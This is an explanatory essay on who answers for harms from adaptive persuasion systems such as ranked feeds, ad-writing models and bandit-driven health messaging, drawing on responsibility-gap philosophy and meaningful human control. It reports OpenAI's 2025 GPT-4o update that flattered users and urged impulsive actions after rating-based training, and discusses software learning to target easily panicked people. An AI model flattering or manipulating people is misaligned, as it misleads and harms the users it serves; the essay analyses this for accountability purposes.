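# Human accountability for adaptive algorithms that persuade

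## How adaptive persuasion systems work and what accountability requires

An adaptive persuasion system is software that chooses which message to show someone, records how that person responds, and uses the record to choose later messages. Ranked social media feeds and advertising systems work this way, as do chatbots over a longer cycle. Health researchers run smaller versions that encourage people to exercise or manage their diabetes. The people who build and operate such a system set its goal and often supply its material, but they do not pick the message each recipient gets and often cannot explain why one message works better than another. When the system changes what people believe and harm follows, it can be unclear who should answer for the harm and whether it matters that somebody approved the message.

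### The adaptive loop

In *The algorithmic persuasion framework in online communication*, Zarouali, Boerman and colleagues (2022) divide algorithmic persuasion into five parts: the input data, the algorithm, the persuasion attempt, the way the recipient processes it, and its effects. The parts form a circle because a user's reaction to one message becomes data for choosing the next, and they regard this as the key difference from traditional persuasion. Advertisers have always revised campaigns after looking at sales, but software can revise them separately for each viewer without anyone deciding on the change.

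Reduced to its steps, the loop is: choose a message, observe the response, update the estimate of what works, choose again. The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed shows one version. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, takes in a user's recent likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, block its author, and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of these estimates:

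score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

The system assigns positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It puts the highest-scoring posts in the feed, then adds whatever the user does next to the history it uses for its next estimates.

Advertising systems use the same loop, but more slowly. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model called AdLlama to write advertisements. Meta collected past cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same picture and targeting, and marked the text with more clicks per view as the better of each pair. It used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores a text by how well it is likely to perform, and then adjusted AdLlama to write texts that scored higher. In a ten-week randomised test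 of 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, those given AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those given a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. Even for Meta's own purposes, clicks were a stand-in for purchases, which would have been a truer measure but are too rare to give a steady signal.

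Chatbot developers can use feedback on one version to train the next. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using training based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the shift to several changes acting together and said the ratings had probably amplified it, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

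The speed at which these systems adapt affects accountability, because slower ones give people more chances to stop a change. X's feed can adjust to a user's latest like the next time they open it, whereas AdLlama and GPT-4o changed only when engineers trained a new version and someone decided to release it. All three systems measure success by something the recipient does, such as a click or a rating, and none measures belief, so a change in belief can be a by-product. It therefore helps to use the definition in *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), which defines AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, intended or not. Zarouali and colleagues keep the older requirement of a deliberate attempt by a persuader, which would exclude many of the cases where it is hardest to find someone to hold accountable.

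### A worked example: three messages from a health agency

Suppose a public health agency wants people to book a vaccination. Its staff write and approve three text messages. A reassuring one leads 4% of recipients to book, a frightening one about the disease 6%, and a practical one with clinic times 5%. All figures in this example are invented. Nobody at the agency knows these rates at the start.

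The software first sends each message to 1,000 people, which on average would bring 40, 60 and 50 bookings. After that, 90% of people get the message with the best record so far, and the other 10% get one of the three at random. The random trials keep adding evidence about all three messages, in case the early leader was merely lucky. After 1,000 recipients each, the practical message would be ahead of the frightening one by luck about one time in six. Programmers call this rule epsilon-greedy, where epsilon is the share reserved for random trials. *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025), a review of such methods, attributes the rule's lasting appeal to the fact that it is straightforward and takes little computation.

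Once the frightening message has settled into the lead, its share of recipients is

0.90 + (0.10 × 1/3) ≈ 0.933,

or about 93%. For the next 100,000 people the rule produces these rounded results:

| Message | Response rate (invented) | Recipients | Expected bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 4% | 3,333 | 133 |
| Frightening | 6% | 93,333 | 5,600 |
| Practical | 5% | 3,333 | 167 |

That makes 5,900 bookings, against 5,000 from an even split, so the software has done well by the agency's own measure. But no one chose to send the frightening message to 93% of the public. The writers approved three messages, a manager asked for more bookings, and a programmer set the split at 90 to 10. Nothing in the program refers to fear. Still, anyone who read the rule could have worked out beforehand that one message would reach about 93% of people, and that it might be the frightening one.

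Real programmes use more elaborate methods. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) lists several that treat the choice of health message as a "bandit" problem, named after the problem of a gambler who must find the best slot machine by playing. HeartSteps, which suggests physical activity, uses Thompson sampling, a method that tries each option about as often as the evidence suggests it is likely to be the best. The DIAMANTE trial extended the approach to diabetes. A contextual bandit also uses facts about the recipient or the moment, so it can settle on different messages for different people. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Smeddinck and colleagues, 2025), the bandit picks only the type of message, and a language model writes the words to suit the recipient's circumstances, such as that day's confidence about exercising. An agency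 using such a system could approve every type of message without seeing most of the texts it sent.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Whether the agency has done anything wrong depends partly on how the frightening message works. Persuasion, broadly, is any change in someone's beliefs or intentions that comes about through communication, and much of it is welcome. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which forgoes that process by deceiving them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) puts more weight on exploited vulnerabilities and concealed purposes, so some influence would count as manipulation even if it contained no false statement.

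A text that gives the true risk of dying from the disease may frighten readers and still give them a reason to book, but one that exaggerates the risk deceives them. An accurate text could also become exploitative if it went mainly to people who are prone to panic. A contextual bandit could learn to target them without any data marked "anxious", because people who open messages at three in the morning book more often after a scare. The booking rate doesn't distinguish these cases, because a person who weighed a real risk and a person who panicked each count as one booking. To find out whether it is manipulating people, the agency has to read the messages and look at who receives them.

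### Accountability and moral responsibility

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability, a word often used loosely for good conduct, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrow enough for an observer to check whether accountability exists in a given case. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation. Another body may impose them, so an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still counts as a forum if parliament acts on the findings. Consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

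If complaints about the frightening message reached a parliamentary committee and it summoned the agency's director, the director would have to explain how 93% of recipients came to get the message. The committee could ask why nobody set a limit, condemn the campaign, and press the minister to act. If the agency had only posted the 93% figure on its website, Bovens would call that transparency. A forum such as the committee needs transparency, but transparency doesn't oblige anyone in particular to examine anything. Control also differs from accountability, because a supervisor with the power to switch off the software may never have to justify leaving it on.

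Forums also face what Bovens, following the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. In the example, the contributors are the writers, the manager, the programmer and perhaps an outside company (the provider) that built the software for the agency that used it (the deployer). Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed. It can hold the organisation itself to account, without first sorting out the individuals. It can call on the person at the top to answer for everyone, or on any member to answer for the whole organisation. It can also judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but it requires knowing who did what, which is hard to establish when so many people are involved.

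Moral responsibility, a separate matter, means being fairly open to praise or blame for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, which usually means some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them; and freedom to act otherwise. Adaptive systems make the conditions of control and knowledge harder to meet. The writer of the frightening text knew what it contained but could not control how many people would get it, while the programmer controlled the rule that governed its reach but may never have read the text. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems due to answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for blame.

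The person who has to answer for a harm is not always the person to blame for it. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a subordinate's error that the minister could not have known about. An engineer may knowingly tune a system to exploit lonely people and never have to explain it. The encyclopedia's entry describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of earlier reports. They concluded that the blame was hard to pin on any single person. That difficulty is no reason for a court or regulator to stop asking the manufacturer for an explanation.

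### Opacity and what disclosure can cure

The first step in Bovens's accountability relationship is for the actor to explain its conduct. Many adaptive systems make this difficult because they rely on opaque models, or black boxes, in which people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. In 2016, the sociologist and computer scientist Jenna Burrell traced this opacity to three sources: companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to read code, and learned models operate at a scale and complexity that do not match human reasoning, so even a specialist with full access may fail to follow them.

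Disclosing an algorithm's code ends its secrecy, and a court can appoint an expert or an agency can hire an auditor to read the code for people who cannot. But a large learned model remains opaque even with both remedies, as X's feed shows. X released the feed's code in January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish everything that determines which posts users see, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. A competent reader can now study the scoring formula and the filters. But X has also removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system and left the transformer to judge relevance. The code therefore shows that a high predicted chance of a reply can lift a post, but not why the model expects a particular user to reply to it. In May 2026 X added a small trained model that outsiders can run, which lets them observe its outputs but not the reasons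 for them. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because the role of X's AI model in the ranking remained unclear.

Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler (2020) argue in *Managing Algorithmic Accountability* that learned models need not stay opaque. Programmers were already complaining in the 1960s that they could not predict what their own software would do, but visualisation tools and teams of specialists have since made much of it easier to understand. People can also test a learned model by experiment, even when they cannot follow its logic.

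The health agency's software, by contrast, is hardly opaque. It uses one rule and three response rates, so the director could tell the committee exactly how the frightening message came to reach 93% of people. The director still could not explain why fear moved people more than reassurance did, because that depends on facts about the audience that even full access to the model would not reveal.

### Decision support, supervised autonomy and autonomy

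Organisations can place people at different points in the loop. In decision support, the system recommends and a human decides each case. Suppose clinic staff see a recommended message for each patient and either approve it or override it by rejecting or changing it. If they approve everything, the frightening message still reaches 93% of patients. If they replace the frightening message in one case out of five, its share falls to about 75%. Reviewing 100,000 messages at ten seconds each takes about 278 hours. The review's usefulness depends on how often the reviewers disagree with the software and whether they disagree in the right cases.

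Meta's advertising tool is a real example of the division of labour in the agency's original scheme, where a person approves the wording and software determines how many people see it. Advertisers can edit or ignore AdLlama's suggestions, and they can select up to five variants. Meta's delivery system then favours the variants that perform best. A campaign can therefore consist entirely of texts that a person approved, even though no one approved its overall shape.

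In supervised autonomy, the system acts while a human watches and can step in. Suppose an agency employee follows the campaign on a dashboard and withdraws the frightening message after complaints. By then, 30,000 people have received a text, and about 28,000 of them have had the frightening one. OpenAI handled its flattering model in a similar way, with staff supervising the release rather than individual answers. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. Staff monitored it over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began a full return to the earlier version on Monday. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because test users seemed to like it. Supervisors depend on what they can see, and if the agency's dashboard showed only bookings, they would see the frightening message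 as its greatest success.

A fully autonomous system acts within goals and limits that people set beforehand, without anyone approving individual outputs. (In moral philosophy, autonomy means a person's capacity to act on their own thoughts and motives.) X's feed ranks posts this way, within a set of filters and weights. The agency's scheme is also autonomous if nobody monitors it, and people then choose only the stock of messages, the goal, the 90/10 split and any limits. A rule that no message may go to more than half of the recipients would cut the number of people who get the frightening message from about 93,000 to 50,000. If the rest got the practical message instead, the agency would lose roughly 430 of its 5,900 bookings. Someone would have to decide whether the limit justified that loss, and could later have to defend the decision.

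### Three views

There are three views on who should answer when a system like this changes what people believe. The first is that no one can fairly be blamed for an outcome that no one controlled or foresaw. The second is that a human should have to make the final decision, so that there is always someone to answer for it. The third is that the organisation should answer for the system's effects whether or not anyone in it understands the model. Supporters of these views disagree about whether accountability needs someone to blame, whether reviewers change which messages go out, whether advising can be distinguished from acting when the system's output is a message, and how far anyone can trace a belief to the system that influenced it.

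## The view that no one can fairly be blamed for what a learning system does

The argument for this view began with machines that move around, and only later reached machines that send messages. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave it its standard form. In outline it runs:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it.
2. Controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do.
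3. The makers and operators of a machine that learns in use cannot predict what it will do.
4. So it is unfair to blame either of them for what it does.

The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect, and takes on responsibility along with control. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that. A few accidents are nobody's fault. For example, Matthias thinks that nobody is to blame, and that society bears the loss, if a NASA technician steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole.

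He then imagines a rover that remembers how hard each kind of ground was to cross and chooses its own route. When it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no such command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. He also describes a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but cannot predict who will wait on a given day. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its errors are a necessary part of learning, not a defect. The health agency's random trials work the same way, because they keep sending some people the least effective message.

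The premise about prediction is less convincing for the vaccination campaign than for the lift. Matthias considers the reply that operators can at least predict statistically, but dismisses it in a footnote because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error. That is a fair answer to the executive, who is complaining about one long wait, but a poor one to a parliamentary committee complaining about a proportion, because the 90/10 rule made it predictable that one message would dominate. The premise becomes more plausible if a language model writes each text, or if the software sorts recipients by patterns that nobody thought to look for.

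### Sparrow's argument from autonomous weapons

Matthias asks only about the people who make and operate the machine. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, also asks whether the machine itself could be responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it had reasons of a sort, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither encouraged nor foresaw, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot be to blame either, because blaming it implies that it could appropriately be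 punished, and only someone who can suffer can be punished.

Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the people killed in it. That requirement does not easily apply to feeds and advertisements. Even in war, Sparrow accepts that no one is responsible for some accidents, and he objects only to weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

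Sparrow also concedes that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, using it is like firing long-range artillery. Some shells will land off target, and the officer who fires accepts that risk. Software that picks among three texts, or ranks posts by a weighted score, is unpredictable in this way. A chatbot that plans a conversation over many turns is a harder case, but Sparrow's stronger argument would apply only if the chatbot chose its own ends.

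The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) argues against Sparrow that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not, and that if it is not, responsibility can fall on the people in the causal chain. Sparrow had tried to describe a middle ground with the example of child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too immature to be responsible for them. The comparison may count against him. If an officer sent armed children into a village and people died, most people would blame the officer, and would blame him more because the children could not be held responsible.

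### Many hands

The problem of many hands can also leave an inquiry without a culprit. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum was among those who applied it to computing in the 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her for the point that moral responsibility still exists in such cases. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a responsibility gap using the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, another had not checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. In a responsibility gap, even a complete record of what everyone did would leave no one to blame.

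Suppose the agency's manager had asked for a limit on the frightening message and someone forgot to set it. The committee might never discover who made that mistake, but someone did. If everyone had done all that could reasonably be asked of them, there would be no one to find. The two situations can look the same from outside, and an organisation that would rather not investigate has a motive to claim that everyone acted reasonably even when someone did not.

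### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of four problems. They call his position "fatalism" because he treats the gap as new and intractable. The table applies their distinctions to the vaccination campaign.

| Gap | What is missing | In the vaccination campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone open to blame for wrongdoing | The writers, the manager and the programmer all have a fair excuse for the alarm the campaign caused |
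| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | A nurse cannot tell a patient why the system picked the frightening text for him |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to a forum | The company that built the software refuses to tell the committee how it works |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | The programmer looks only at bookings and thinks that fear is somebody else's concern |

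The gaps also have different causes. A gap in public accountability can open even if a system does not learn, when decisions that officials used to make face to face with citizens pass to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. People can fail in active responsibility because they do not realise they have a duty, lack the training to fulfil it, or lack the strength to resist pressure from above.

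Matthias's argument, if it works, shows only the gap in culpability, since the agency's director could still explain the 90/10 rule to the committee. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give reasons to care about culpability too. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and the public may pick a scapegoat if it finds no one to blame.

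### The choice of the person persuaded

A rover or a bomb does its damage directly, but a message does it through what the reader decides to do. Suppose a father reads the frightening text and keeps his daughter out of school for a month. The agency could say that he made that decision and is responsible for the lost month. Sparrow states the principle behind this defence, which is that when people act autonomously, no one else can be responsible for what they do. In a note he admits that this is too simple, since others may share responsibility for the circumstances in which a person acts.

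How far the father's choice protects the agency from blame depends on how the text influenced him. Most of the responsibility is his if the text gave the true risk and he overreacted, but if it made the disease sound ten times deadlier than it is, he was reasoning from a falsehood the agency sent him. Sparrow raises a similar problem about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. The pilot decides to fire, but if the computer was wrong, there is still the question of who is responsible for the information. And if the software had learned to send the text late at night to parents who panic easily, it would have been exploiting the weakness that led him to decide badly. The agency's defence is therefore weakest in cases of manipulation, where people have the most reason to want someone to blame.

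It is also weaker for a whole campaign than for a single reader. The agency cannot know what one father will do, but it expects about 6 in every 100 people who get the frightening text to book. It could use the same kind of trial to estimate how many will react harmfully. The overall effect can be foreseen even though each recipient is free to ignore the message.

### Messages without an author

Messages normally express what somebody means, but a generated message may not. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, contrasts a thermometer, whose designer knows what it will show at any temperature, with Google's driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, which perhaps no one had considered before the software produced them. He distinguishes a message's content from its force, which is what a speaker does by uttering it, such as asserting, warning or promising. The software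 can supply the content, but the force may belong to the person or company using the software, or to nobody.

People wrote the agency's three original texts, so this problem would arise only if a language model wrote the messages. Suppose it told some parents, falsely, that two children at the local school were in intensive care. No one at the agency wrote that sentence, believed it or wanted anyone else to believe it. Nickel's example of insincere software is a navigation system whose engineers take money from a coffee retailer to send drivers past its shops. He counts the directions as insincere because the engineers intended them to mislead. A system that learned from coffee sales could send drivers on the same detours without anyone intending it. The drivers would be equally misled, but the directions would not be insincere in Nickel's sense.

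Nickel proposes treating the software as a proxy. If a father sends his eight-year-old to buy flour and lets her choose the brand, people who want to know why she bought that flour should ask him. Law or convention can make the same arrangement for software, so that whoever deploys it answers for what it says. Without a clear rule, the deployer can "muddy the waters". For example, an airline whose system sold tickets at outdated prices might claim it had never agreed to those sales.

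Under the proxy rule, the parents should take their complaint to the agency, but the rule does not show that anyone there was at fault. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that it even settles who should answer. A promise or an assertion commits a particular speaker to a particular listener, and in a conversation with a chatbot that speaker appears to be the chatbot. Löhr concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or people need a broader idea of responsibility. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, this also affects when their output can give people a reason to believe something. On that view, the parents may have had less reason to trust the text than they supposed, but they could hardly have known that when it arrived under the agency's name.

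### Answering for the decision to deploy

A common reply to Matthias is that he looks for control at the wrong moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, yet he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since it follows responsibility back to an earlier decision. On this view, someone can still be to blame even though nobody could predict what the machine would do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply tracing to a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission, and to a car company manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over such decisions. Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, though he calls this a different point.

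Tracing blame back to an earlier decision works well when that decision was careless. If the director let a language model text 100,000 people without anyone reading a sample, the fact that nobody could have predicted the sentence about intensive care would be no defence. Tracing works less well when the decision to deploy was a good one. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022) argues that a justified decision to take a risk, made without negligence or recklessness, may not be enough for genuine moral responsibility when things go wrong. For example, if a surgeon rightly recommended an operation and a rare complication followed, few people would blame the surgeon.

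Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people sometimes lack both control and knowledge when the harm occurs, but still attributes the harm to those who delegated the task, including the people who designed and approved the system as well as the person who used it. They are the right people to judge, but not necessarily to blame. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the system's purpose did not justify imposing that risk. In one of Porter's imaginary cases, an adaptive study assistant shows a seventeen-year-old increasingly graphic accounts of Nazi experiments on children, although its developers had taken care to keep out racist and sexist language. For persuasive systems, purpose may matter most, because a risk of needless alarm that is acceptable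 when the aim is to increase vaccinations may be unacceptable when the aim is to get clicks.

One can also reject the premise that control requires prediction. A manager controls whether sales staff visit customers without knowing what each salesperson will say. Similarly, the director controls the frightening texts, because starting the campaign sends them and stopping it stops them. This objection succeeds, but blame requires knowledge as well as control, and a person can control a process with no way of knowing its effects.

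Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disputes the conclusion more directly. He thinks moral responsibility is flexible enough to include the machines themselves, because people can sanction them and correct their behaviour. OpenAI did something like this when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. But withdrawing the model was not an apology to anyone who had acted on its bad advice, and the decision was made by people, who could have been asked why they released it. As Oimann and Tollon point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, this debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, including how much weight to give to reactions such as resentment. Correcting the software may achieve most of the purpose of blame if that purpose is to improve future behaviour, but it does not close the gap in culpability if blame is a form of resentment that someone has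 to deserve.

### Gaps worth accepting

Some critics accept that there are gaps in responsibility but deny that they are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. People accept this if engineers have kept the risk as low as feasible and have not imposed it unfairly on anyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers would be judging their own conduct if they set the standard. Setting a standard is even harder for persuasion, because there is no agreed figure for how many people a health campaign may frighten needlessly, whereas an engineer can say what load a bridge must bear.

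In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice every option does some moral wrong, and whoever chooses has to live with it. Handing the choice to a machine can spare people that burden, provided they accept that no one is then fully responsible. This argument is compatible with all of Matthias's premises and rejects only the assumption that a gap must be bad. It has some force in an emergency ward but less in the vaccination campaign, where a public body can openly debate whether limiting the frightening message is worth the lost bookings. If the decision were left to the software, it would not weigh that trade-off, because it counts bookings and takes no account of the alarm the message causes.

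### Effects that were unforeseeable even in kind

Most of the harms described so far were foreseeable in general, though not in detail. The agency could have known that frightening messages make some people overreact, even if it could not have known that a particular father would keep his daughter at home. The hardest cases involve a new kind of effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Batya Friedman's example of a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself. It spread much faster than he had expected, and Friedman asked whether he had really been negligent, given how little experience anyone had of worms at the time. Nobody would accept that excuse today, and since OpenAI published its account in 2025, no developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings can claim that flattery was unforeseeable.

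Suppose, however, that neighbours compare the agency's texts, notice that they differ, and conclude that the agency secretly knows who is at risk. Those who got the reassuring message decide that they do not need the vaccine. Every message was accurate, the staff had tested all three, the campaign was worth its known risks, and nobody had ever seen people react this way. Here Matthias is right that no one deserves blame. Tracing the harm leads back to a decision, but the decision was a good one, and Porter could attribute the harm to the people who made that decision without blaming them. The director would still have to explain to the committee what had happened. The staff's excuse would last only until they learned of the effect, because anyone who then let the campaign continue would do so knowingly. How soon they learned of it would depend on whether the agency had given anyone the job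 of looking for such effects.

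## The view that a human should make the final decision

The most direct way to make someone answer for a system's messages is to require a named person, with the authority to refuse, to approve each one before it goes out. Suppose a nurse at one of the agency's clinics reviews the text that the software recommends for each patient. It recommends the frightening one for a woman whose husband died of the disease last month. The nurse knows about the death, which the software has no record of, so she sends the clinic times instead. If she had approved the frightening text, the patient or the parliamentary committee could have asked her why. Knowing this gives her a reason to read each text before she approves it.

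Much of Matthias's argument about prediction also doesn't apply when she approves the text, because she sees it before it has any effect. She may not know why the model produced it, but she can check its facts and consider who will read it. Her approval also gives a generated message an author, which it would otherwise lack. If an official had approved the false sentence about two children in intensive care, parents could hold that official accountable for it, and the agency could hardly claim that nobody there had meant it.

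### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control", meaning that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the phrase, but nobody had a detailed account of what it required. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, took it to mean that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

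In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. An operator may press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, or may control one part of a process but not the parts that matter more. The nurse is partly in the second position, since she can change one patient's text but not the 90/10 split.

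Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help is not responding to reasons he himself accepts. Someone who has been brainwashed or subliminally persuaded may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together, and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing.

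**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts changed, the system's behaviour should change to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the software would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

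The vaccination software has a similar defect. It tracks bookings, which the agency wants partly because it assumes that people who book have understood the risk. If the frightening message began to cause panic while bookings stayed steady, the software would keep sending it to 93% of people, even if everyone at the agency thought the panic was a good reason to stop. The agency could correct this by making the software count complaints as well as bookings. It could also leave the software unchanged and restrict its use, for example by banning texts at night, much as a city might give self-driving cars their own lanes because they cannot deal safely with cyclists.

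**Tracing** means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. In the drunk driver's case, tracing was a way to assign blame after a harm, but here it is a requirement to meet before the system starts.

A single person needs to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, although between them they know everything they need to. The same could easily happen at the agency if the programmer knew that one message would dominate but left messaging to the manager, and the manager accepted responsibility but believed that the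 software was finding the best text for each person.

The nurse also has a duty to find out whether she will have time to read the texts and the power to change them. This applies Van den Hoven's argument that a pilot should check before a flight, or have others check, that the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a later crash, even if he could do nothing by then. The designers must make this check possible, and by the same reasoning the agency must answer the nurse honestly.

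These conditions support putting a well-informed person in charge, but they do not require a human to make the final decision on every message. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures can keep control of a weapon even if no operator is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, though they doubt that existing procedures and training are good enough. So a director who understood the 90/10 rule, capped the frightening message and accepted responsibility for the result might have meaningful control without reading any of the 100,000 texts, while a nurse who approved every text unread would not.

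Meaningful control does not make a system's purpose acceptable. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because they control it. The same would be true of a manager who deliberately set persuasive software to frighten people who panic easily.

### From weapons to information operations

Military researchers extended the idea to persuasion through their work on information operations, which are organised attempts to influence what a population believes. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who work for Dutch and Australian defence research organisations, wrote a paper on defending against foreign campaigns on social media. It begins with the stabbings at Bondi Junction in Sydney in April 2024. Accounts on X, some of them pro-Kremlin, falsely named a university student as the attacker. His name appeared about 72,000 times, but many of those mentions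 were in posts meant to correct the rumour. Software that deleted every post naming him would also have deleted the corrections.

A human reviewer can supply that context, but van Diggelen and colleagues also give reasons that concern the people affected by moderation. Automated errors can repeatedly harm the same minorities. If a machine wrongly silences a whistleblower, it is unclear who should answer for the mistake. People may also see the removal of a post as oppression by a machine and resist. These reasons are strongest for deleting posts and banning users, which the paper treats as riskier than slowing the spread of a post or teaching people to recognise false claims. According to the paper, even teaching can become manipulative if the sender hides who they are and what they want.

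The paper compares decision support with teaming, in which the division of work changes with the situation. An analyst might study some cases closely and hand others to the software. Decision support makes clear who decided, but van Diggelen and colleagues warn that giving a human the final say does not guarantee control. The software may have missed something important or examined some accounts more closely than others, and a reviewer who sees only its recommendations can easily accept them. They want the software to explain its advice in a way that makes the reviewer think critically, because an explanation can also persuade the reviewer that the machine is right.

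Teaming is meant to keep people familiar with the whole task and help them learn when to trust the software. It also makes it harder to establish afterwards who decided what, unless someone records each handover. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose such records for military AI, along with compulsory human checkpoints when the stakes pass a set threshold. They share the worry about advice, arguing that software that ranks options narrows what a commander will consider before any review begins. These claims all rest on argument rather than measurement. The warning by van Diggelen and colleagues draws on workshops with ten experts, a scenario and existing literature. Experiments on reviewers are a better test of it.

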